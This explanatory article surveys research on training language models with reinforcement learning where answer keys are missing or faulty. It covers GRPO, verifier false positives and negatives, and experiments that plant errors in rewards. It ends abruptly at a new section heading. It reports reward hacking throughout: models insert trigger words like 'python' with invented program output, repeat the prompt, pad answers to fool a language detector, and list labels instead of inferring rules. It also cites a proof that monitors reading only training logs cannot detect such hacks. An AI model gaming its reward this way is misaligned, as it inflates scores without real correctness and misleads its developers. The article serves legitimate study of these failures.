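# Training AI models on their own reasoning when there is no answer key, and the biases this can introduce

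## How models are trained on their own reasoning, and what it means to have no answer key

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it tends to do better on hard questions when it writes out intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers first elicited traces with prompts, some as simple as "Let's think step by step". They now also train models on traces. The model writes several attempts at a question, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

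For an arithmetic problem or a programming exercise, the score can come from an answer key or a set of tests. For a forecast, a long proof, a piece of medical advice or a moral question, there may be no answer key, so developers use another correctness signal, meaning any score that training treats as a sign that an answer or a reasoning trace is right. The score can be based on the answer the model gives most often, a list of criteria, or another model's verdict. All of these signals are sometimes wrong. Training applies the signal to thousands or millions of responses, so a consistent mistake in the signal can teach the model a bias.

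### Traces, policies and two ways of training

A model asked how long a 180-kilometre journey takes at 72 kilometres an hour might write "180 ÷ 72 = 2.5" and then "2.5 hours". The division is the trace, and "2.5 hours" is the answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) write the prompt as x and the response as y. The response consists of a trace c and an answer a, which a program extracts from a marked box.

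A model can produce different reasoning traces for the same question because it samples each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y to a question x, written π(y | x), is the product of its token probabilities, and this distribution over responses is called the policy. If a policy solves a problem in two out of eight attempts, it already gives correct responses a reasonable probability, and training can help just by increasing it.

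One way to train a model on its own reasoning is to fine-tune it on selected traces. Developers sample many responses, keep those that pass a filter, and train the model to reproduce them as it would human writing. The Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), for example, kept traces that reached the accepted answer. The other way is reinforcement learning (RL), which doesn't use a fixed set of examples. The model writes responses, a reward function scores each one, and an update makes each response more or less likely based on its score. The updated model then writes the next batch.

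*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes fine-tuning on filtered samples and reinforcement learning (RL) as the same kind of update, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. In ordinary fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1. With filtered samples, it is the same for every response that reached a correct answer and zero for the rest. In RL, it can vary in size and can be negative, so the update also makes bad responses less likely. In the paper's experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, training on filtered fresh samples from the current policy beat training on filtered samples from the starting model, and RL with positive and negative coefficients beat both.

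### Verifiable rewards and the GRPO update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for refining open models after their initial training. The older method, RL from human feedback, scores responses with a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's preferences. RLVR puts a verifier in its place. In *Tulu 3* the verifier was a deterministic function v that extracted the answer, compared it with the key, and returned 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then maximized

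$$\mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and β sets the price of moving. About 30,000 prompts went in: school word problems from the GSM8K collection, harder problems from MATH, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the 70-billion-parameter model, already at 93.5% on GSM8K, stayed there. Adding a reward model's scores on top of the verified ones seemed only to bring in noise.

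The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that the company trained by RL alone, with no prior fine-tuning on human-written traces, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the trace between the right tags. The content of the trace earned no reward. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer, with more checking and more reconsidered steps. They were also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore alternated fine-tuning and RL. It fine-tuned the model on a small dataset, applied RL, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples (selected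 traces together with non-reasoning data), and applied RL again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes this sequence stage by stage.

*Tulu 3* used an algorithm that needs an extra network to estimate how well a response ought to score. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* had introduced and which takes that estimate from the other responses to the same prompt. The policy writes G responses, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each response receives an advantage:

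$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight responses and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each rewarded response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two rewarded responses more likely and the other six less likely. The size of each step is limited, and there is usually a KL penalty like the one above.

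A rewarded response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are rewarded. If the verifier had rewarded only one of the eight responses, that response's advantage would have been +2.65. If it had rewarded seven, each of them would have had an advantage of +0.38. When all eight responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The formula does not account for whether a response is correct. If one of the two rewarded responses is wrong, it still receives +1.73, the same as the right one. If the model cannot solve the problem at all and the verifier mistakenly passes one wrong response, that response gets the largest push possible in a group of eight. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, states more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

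When the reward depends only on the outcome, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the response's advantage to all of its tokens alike. Training therefore reinforces mistakes that cancel out to give a correct answer, and it discourages sound steps when a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong. Some developers respond by adding criteria that penalize spurious steps, even where an answer key exists, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such criteria. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that current algorithms "fully TRUST" the reward, and notes that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a collection of reasoning steps that trained annotators graded with care.

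RL makes rewarded responses more likely, but how much it adds beyond that is less clear. *DeepSeekMath* found that RL made the majority answer among several samples more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. It explained this by saying that training had made the model more likely to give correct responses it could already produce, which later writers call sharpening. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the larger claim that new patterns of reasoning emerged during training, though it also says the starting model had substantial potential.

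### Five situations that share the name "no ground truth"

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. For general requests it had no rule to use instead, so it used preference-based rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build and leaves the problem open.

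People say "no ground truth" of many tasks besides writing, and these tasks have little in common. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. A task may have only some of these properties, and what developers can use in place of an answer key depends largely on which ones are missing.

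Often a question has a correct answer that nobody has written down. A new mathematics problem has a single correct number as its solution, but labelling a million such problems is expensive, and He and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to get as models match or pass human experts. Some systems also generate the questions. In *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model composes problems for a second to solve, so no answer key can exist in advance. The second model answers each problem several times, its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and every response that matches it earns a reward of 1. Other methods reward confidence instead, for example by measuring how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on particular tokens. Both rewards rely on the assumption that agreement or confidence goes with correctness, though a person could find where it fails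 by working the problems.

A forecast is different, because its answer arrives by itself, but late. Whether a central bank will cut rates in December has no answer in October and a plain one in January. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model states a probability p, and after the event resolves to y = 1 (it happened) or y = 0 (it did not), the reward is

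$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

the negative of what forecasters call the Brier score. This reward favours honest probabilities. If the event's true chance is q, the expected reward is −[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²], which is highest when p equals q. With q at 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, and a forecast of certainty earns −0.30. Any single outcome is still a noisy guide. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, about 30% of events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 0.7 do not happen, and in each of those cases the reward counts against a good forecast. This error averages out over many events, which makes forecasting the most benign of the five situations.

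A model's forecast of a real event can't be scored until the event resolves. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained on live questions for eight consecutive days as events resolved, and accuracy generally improved from day to day. The usual way to avoid the wait is to train on questions that have already resolved, but their outcomes may have appeared in the model's original training text, in which case a high reward can reflect memory instead of prediction. The form of the reward also matters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that for free-form questions, where the model must name the outcome as well as state its confidence, the Brier score alone gave the model little incentive to guess on hard questions. Adding a point for a correct guess improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score on the validation questions, and the model then answered "Unknown" only about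 4% of the time.

For a long proof, a correct answer exists and may be on file, but checking a response against it is slow and takes an expert. Two valid proofs of the same theorem can have almost no sentences in common, so matching text doesn't work. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids matching for long answers like these by rewarding a reasoning trace for making a reference answer more probable under the model. Other developers use a grader that scores individual steps, or have the model write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

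Medical advice may be accurate but leave out an important warning, or be complete but impossible for the patient to follow, so no single reference answer could serve as the key. The common substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to extend RL beyond tasks with checkable answers. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care, 3 for asking about current medication and 2 for plain language. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, so a response that meets the first and last scores 7 out of 10. Scoring criteria separately makes the score easier to inspect, but it also makes the reward depend heavily on the verifier, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes. The reward also depends on which criteria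 the rubric's writer chose and how they weighted them.

In all these cases, informed people would roughly agree on the verdict if they had the label, the outcome, the time or a good enough list. On some other questions, such as whether a state should permit assisted dying, they would still disagree. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) includes political deliberation on climate policy, migration and bioethics in this group, because perspectives legitimately diverge when the underlying values do. More facts may not resolve these disagreements, which are partly "about which facts matter and how" (*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, 2026).

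Developers have two main substitutes for an answer key on moral questions. They can have a judge score the response against criteria for good moral reasoning, which makes those criteria the standard, or they can change the question to one that has a key. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the prompt names a perspective, such as a liberal's or a conservative's view of government assistance, and the trained model has to pick the option that fits it. Survey data can supply a key for how liberals answer, but not for how much assistance a government ought to give. A reasoning trace that mentions several viewpoints may still come from a model that has learned only one. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) compared six responses to one moral case from models trained with three different algorithms. All six named various stakeholders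 but followed the same reasoning to the same recommendation.

Real tasks often combine several of these categories. Advising a patient on a risky operation involves facts that can be checked in a textbook, a forecast of the outcome, a judgement of how well the explanation reads, and a view about how much risk is worth taking. If the training signal is a single overall score, we can't tell from it which of these parts was misjudged.

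### Errors in the reward, and two meanings of bias

A verifier produces a false positive when it rewards a bad response and a false negative when it withholds a reward from a good one. A program that compares strings produces a false negative when the answer key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". Gupta and Joshi also cite a false positive in which language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Their survey includes a comparison on MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Whether a reward counts as a false positive also depends on what the reward is for. Rewarding a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a true positive if only the answer matters, but a false positive if the reasoning matters too.

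Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality actually wanted. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent and that optimization widens the gap between the two. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward without raising quality, and it can happen even when no model acts as judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Models trained with RLVR listed labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

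Whether errors do lasting damage depends on their pattern as well as their frequency. Random errors depend on nothing in the response except whether it is right, while systematic errors correlate with some other property of the prompt or response, such as its length, wording or viewpoint. Experiments that deliberately introduce errors show that the two types affect training quite differently.

The word "bias" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. In ordinary use, and in most writing about AI, a model is biased if its answers or reasoning consistently lean in a way the question does not warrant. To a statistician, a measurement is biased if its errors do not average out to zero. The reward a verifier gives is the deserved reward plus b plus noise, where b is the bias and the noise has a mean of zero. Over enough responses, the noise averages out but b remains. Statistical bias can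 produce the everyday kind, as the GRPO formula shows.

If a judge passes 80% of correct long answers and 60% of correct short ones, and a policy writes only correct answers, half of them long, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.458. In large groups, the average advantage is then about +0.22 for a long answer and −0.22 for a short one. Each update makes long answers slightly more likely, although length has no bearing on correctness here. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, about 5.3 million scored responses in total, which is enough for a small, constant push to add up. A judge that passed 70% of both kinds would make the same number of mistakes but would not favour either length. Adding the same bonus to every response would not favour either length, because subtracting the group's mean removes the bonus, so only the part of b that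 differs between responses to the same prompt affects the advantages.

To build training data for its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of responses. Such judges can favour whichever response comes first, so DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with randomly assigned positions and averaged the verdicts. This turned a systematic error into a random one that tends to cancel out. Randomising positions would not have removed a preference for longer responses, because a response has the same length in either position, so the company also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses across the whole dataset.

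That kind of correction requires somebody to know about the error, and the five situations differ in this respect too. When the majority vote supplies the key, the signal's errors are the mistakes the policy already makes most often, and rewarding agreement reinforces them. Only an outside check would reveal them. Where people disagree about the standard itself, the statistician's definition of bias can't be applied, because b is the distance from the reward a response deserves, and people don't agree on what that reward is. One can still measure a lean in the model, but only against a standard somebody has chosen, and two auditors who choose different standards can find opposite biases in the same answers.

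## What happens when errors are planted in the reward on purpose

Measuring the damage a faulty verifier does requires knowing the right answers. Several research groups have therefore taken tasks with a reliable answer key, such as arithmetic or programming problems with thorough tests, and deliberately corrupted the reward. They train the policy on the corrupted reward while tracking the true one. If training works with the clean reward but not with the corrupted one, the planted error caused the failure.

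### Random errors and the quantity J

The simplest error to plant is a random one. Let r* be the true verdict on a response, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let r be the reward the verifier pays. The verifier accepts a wrong response with probability FP and rejects a right one with probability FN, whatever else the response contains. A wrong response then earns FP on average, and a right one earns 1 − FN. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, put both cases in one line:

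$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FP} + (1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN})\,r^*$$

Setting r* to 0 leaves FP, and setting it to 1 gives 1 − FN. The coefficient of r* is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

If the false positive rate (FP) is 0.1 and the false negative rate (FN) is 0.2, then J = 1 − FP − FN = 0.7. Wrong responses earn 0.1 on average and right ones earn 0.8. If the policy solves a quarter of its problems, the mean reward is 0.275, which puts right responses 0.525 above the mean and wrong ones 0.175 below it. A perfect verifier would have put them 0.75 above and 0.25 below, so the errors multiply both gaps by J. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant FP because all responses share it. Dividing by the standard deviation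 then changes the size of the update but not its direction.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for how training proceeds. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In an idealized version of GRPO, with large groups and small steps,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\left[p(1-p)\right]^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, no factor on the right can change sign, so the sign of J settles the direction. When J is above zero, wrong responses die out. At zero there is no systematic movement, and below zero wrong responses take over. Within the first regime the size of J affects only the speed, so a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one to reach the same point. The equation also has a limit that no verifier can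 remove: if the policy never solves a problem, p(1 − p) is zero and it learns nothing from that problem.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. The model started at 12.8% accuracy on held-out problems. After 1,410 steps, it reached 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%, so the effect of training changed direction at zero, as predicted.

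The claim that J affects only the speed is less secure. In theory the runs at J = 0.7 and J = 1 end at the same accuracy, but they were 2.2 points apart when training stopped, and the researchers don't claim to know where the curves would have met. The researchers had also set the KL penalty to zero. With a penalty, their theory predicts that the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty's pull back toward the starting model. That point depends on J, so random errors would also lower the final accuracy.

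Two verifiers with the same J can also lead to different accuracy. At J = 0.3, a model trained with a verifier that made only false negatives reached 16.0%, and one trained with a verifier that made only false positives reached 14.6%. The term σ(p) may explain the difference. At the model's initial accuracy, the first verifier rewards about 4% of responses, all of them correct, while the second rewards about 74%, of which only about one in six are correct. The rarer rewards have a smaller standard deviation, so the equation gives the first verifier an initial push about 2.3 times as strong.

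### How much random flipping a model can tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for some questions, so that every wrong response to those questions was rewarded and every right one was not. With 40% of questions flipped, 60% push the policy the right way and 40% push it the wrong way, which leaves a net signal of 0.2, the same as J when FP and FN are both 0.4. According to Gupta and Joshi, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. Without flips, it reached 75.85%. With 50% of questions flipped, where J is zero, it learned nothing.

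Other models were less robust. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi report similar variation from El Mansouri and colleagues' *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), where random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, so part of the drop fits the revised prediction. Another part may have occurred because the study omitted a standard limit on step size.

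The effect also depends on what the experimenter flips. In Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's study of code training, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This difference does not follow from J alone, since flipping 15% gives a lower J than flipping 10%.

Training can therefore tolerate some errors in the reward, but nobody has shown that this holds generally. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Random rewards have also raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500, so a high score there after noisy training doesn't prove that the model learned from the rewards that were still correct.

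### An error that the policy can trigger

A random error gives training no behaviour to reinforce. Suppose instead that a verifier judges correctly, except that it accepts any response containing a certain phrase. The policy gets half its answers right whether or not it uses the phrase. A response with the phrase earns 1 and one without it earns 0.5 on average, so training reinforces the phrase.

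If 2% of responses contain the phrase when training begins, the false-positive rate is 2%, there are no false negatives, and J is 0.98, which is nearly perfect. Even so, each update makes the phrase more common, because the mean reward is 0.51, and responses with the phrase have an advantage of about +0.98 while the others average about −0.02. As the phrase spreads, the false-positive rate rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0. Once every response contains the phrase, every response gets a reward of 1, all advantages are zero, and learning stops with half the answers still wrong.

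*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of experiment on real models. The models had to add and subtract between three and six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers chose this task because they could generate endless new problems, check every answer exactly, and set the difficulty so that training without planted errors could improve accuracy substantially. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a close relative of GRPO, using four responses to each of 64 problems per step, and then tested them on 500 new problems. The figures below are single-attempt accuracies. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

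| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers written with a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
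| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly delayed training, although OLMo lost 13.5 points under random rejections, which is a lot for a delay. Accepting "Certainly" or a near miss made accuracy level off well below that of the clean run. Accepting "python" made the model lose its ability to do the task. The same pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, with three random seeds, and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

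The two trigger words had such different effects because training reinforced the way of working that came with each word, along with the word itself. Responses rewarded for "Certainly" began "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and continued with mostly sound arithmetic. Responses rewarded for "python" contained Python-like code, followed by a block presented as the code's output. This model could not run the code, so the number in that block was arbitrary. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054.

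When the verifier accepted near misses on either side of the true value, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, leaving little to learn from. The researchers next cut the accepted interval in half and placed it wholly above or wholly below the true value. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet training with it produced worse models, especially for OLMo. The researchers think a one-sided tolerance pushes the model towards consistent overestimation or underestimation. If so, the verifier's systematic error carried over into the model's answers, and the initial error rate was a misleading guide to which verifier was safer.

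Even extreme false negatives did less harm to accuracy. In one experiment the verifier rejected every response in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose as if training had started late. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Neither model ended up bad at arithmetic, but both acquired a habit that the task didn't call for. If a verifier rejected every answer in some subject, the model would have no such workaround and could at best stay at the same level in that subject.

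Some systematic errors were also hard to exploit. When the verifier wrongly accepted responses whose length fell within a set interval, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and training only slowed down. The exception was an interval around 300, close to the average response length under clean training. More of the policy's responses fell within this interval, and it learned to produce even more of them.

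### Which triggers do the damage

To find out what separates a harmless trigger from a ruinous one, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all the responses that contain the trigger t, compute each one's advantage from the true verdicts instead of the corrupted ones, and average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses with the trigger and A* is the true advantage. C(t) is positive when responses with the trigger tend to be better than their group and negative when they tend to be worse.

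They then repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses, training a separate OLMo model for each phrase. Four of these runs show the range of outcomes. The final accuracies are those reached in training.

| Phrase the verifier accepts | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
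| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model rewarded for it learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. That behaviour was common enough at the start for the false reward to entrench it. "Let me verify" was about as unhelpful but less than half as common, and the genuine rewards trained it out before it could spread. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage both led to a plateau. They were part of normal worked solutions, so rewarding correct reasoning also made them more common. Once they appeared in every response, the reward no longer depended on whether the answer was right.

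Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. Both factors clearly matter, but their product doesn't correctly rank even these four phrases by how much harm they did. It is about −0.008 for "let me verify", which did almost no harm, +0.011 for "add the first", which lowered accuracy, and −0.017 for "reason step by", which ruined the model. The original account is safer, namely that a common and unhelpful behaviour leads to collapse, a helpful one leads to a plateau, and a rare and unhelpful one usually fades.

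The effect also depends on how often the trigger is rewarded. When "python" received an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen began to fail, recovered after about step 100, and ended below the clean run. When "python" was rewarded half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was close to ideal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but C(t) uses true verdicts, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger is rewarded. A more likely reason is that honest arithmetic came to receive more reward than the trigger. Invented program output is almost never right, so its average reward is about 0.5 when the trigger is rewarded half the time. Honest arithmetic averages more than that once the model solves over half the problems, and these models were on course to solve about 90%. It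 can never average more than a trigger that is always rewarded.

The starting model matters as much as the verifier. With "python" as the trigger, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model trained as if the verifier were clean, because it never wrote the word. When the verifier accepted near misses, the same model did worse than the untuned ones. It collapsed at most of the tolerances tried, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers when training began. An audit of the verifier alone could not have predicted either result. Researchers who planted biases in rubric judges likewise found that policies exploited some of the biases and never discovered others.

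### Wrong answer keys, and why correcting the gradient does not fix them

An answer key can also be wrong about particular questions, unlike a phrase that works on every question. In Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the wrong entries were answers that a language model had given. Gupta and Joshi describe these answers as the trained model's own errors, while Egashira and colleagues describe them as samples from another model. Either way, they are the kind of mistake the trained model is likely to make, so some of its responses will match the false key.

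Gupta and Joshi report that the damage grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Training on these labels also made the model less likely than the untrained model to get at least one of several attempts right. Performance did not collapse suddenly, because the model could not carry a false answer from one question over to the next. Gupta and Joshi also cover a study by Zhang, in which natural errors had an even milder effect. Incomplete tests for Python exercises raised the training reward by 8.37 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the false positives did not spread over 800 steps.

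J can be high for the whole dataset but negative for a question whose key is wrong. Right answers to that question never match the key, so FN is 1. Some wrong answers do match it, so FP is above 0. J for that question is therefore −FP, and training pushes the model towards the error in the key.

This also explains the limits of a remedy that works well against random errors. If FP and FN are known, Cai and colleagues show how to undo the distortion by replacing the verifier's reward r with

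$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \mathrm{FP}}{1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}}$$

With the rates from the earlier example, an accepted response gets 0.9 / 0.7 = +1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A right response is accepted 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so their average rewards are 1 and 0, which are the true rewards. The correction would have no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it shifts and scales all the rewards in a group alike and the normalization would undo both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update.

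This "backward" correction needs both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J is small. If FP and FN are both 0.45, an accepted response counts as +5.5 and a rejected one as −4.5, so the average is still right but individual updates vary widely. The "forward" correction needs only FN. It gives accepted responses a weight of FN and rejected ones a weight of FN − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the earlier example, where FN is 0.2. The weights then average 0 for a right response and −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, the update directly lowers the probability of wrong responses only, and since probabilities must sum to 1, right responses become more likely. Developers can estimate FN during training by having a small language model re-examine a sample of the responses that the main verifier rejected.

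Gupta and Joshi report that in one test with planted false negatives that depended on format, training with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. They add that nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit.

Both corrections apply the same error rates to every question. On a question with a wrong key, the backward correction still gives +1.29 to the response that matches the false answer and −0.14 to the right one. It can change the size of the gap but not which response gets the higher reward, so fixing the problem would require knowing which entries in the key are false. The forward correction failed on the labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* even when it had the true overall error rates, and only rechecking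 the labels helped. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors that depend on content leave some bias, though their corrections held up in their own tests with such errors.

Checking labels isn't straightforward either. In one attempt to build a deliberately wrong answer key from a model's mistakes, 16.4% of the supposed mistakes were correct, because the original key was incomplete or the program comparing the answers had failed.

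### When updates favour hacked responses over correct ones

Rad and colleagues' equation treats all wrong responses alike. It has no separate term for wrong responses that reliably earn the reward, and Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for such exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of one. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a right response, and they sort responses into three groups: correct ones (G), hacks (H), which are wrong but accepted, and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of its log-probability, meaning the direction in which changing the model's parameters makes that group more likely. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted responses. Training then increases q exactly when

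$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. Suppose correct solutions tend to be tidier than rejected ones, and hacks are tidier still. As the model learns tidiness from its correct solutions, it also becomes more likely to produce hacks. The term is negative when learning to be correct makes the model less likely to produce hacks. If it is negative enough, the share of hacks shrinks even though every hack receives a full reward.

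The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows in proportion to q as long as the gradients stay the same, so it reinforces a hack more when the hack is already common. This fits the result with the three-word phrases, where an unhelpful behaviour took over if it was frequent at the start and faded if it was rare.

A growing share of hacks doesn't by itself mean that accuracy falls, because the verifier may also be accepting more responses overall. If p is now the proportion of responses the verifier accepts, correct responses make up p(1 − q) of the total. Suppose p rises from 0.60 to 0.66 while q rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The reward has gone up by six points, but the proportion of correct responses has slipped from 48% to 46.2%. Moya and colleagues show that the reward rises while correctness falls at some stage of training if and only if, at some moment, the loss from the shift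 towards hacks exceeds the gain from wider acceptance:

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

Someone who has only the verifier cannot see any of these quantities. Imagine two tasks with the same prompts and verifier, where every accepted response is right in one task but some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model goes through the same updates and the training logs have the same statistical distribution. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor working from those logs can tell the two tasks apart. They also prove that no adjustment based on the logs alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses, because a hack in one task may be a correct response in the other. An outside audit of some accepted responses can distinguish the tasks. In their experiments, a correction built from such audits reduced hacks and raised correctness,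 including in a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell.

Egashira and colleagues alternated the corrupted verifier with the true one, which gives an idea of how much outside checking a run might need. When one step in ten used the true verifier, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With "python" as the trigger, the model still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the true verifier on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The corrupted verifier then accepted every answer and gave no training signal, so all further progress came from the steps with the true verifier.

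## Random rewards that raised test scores

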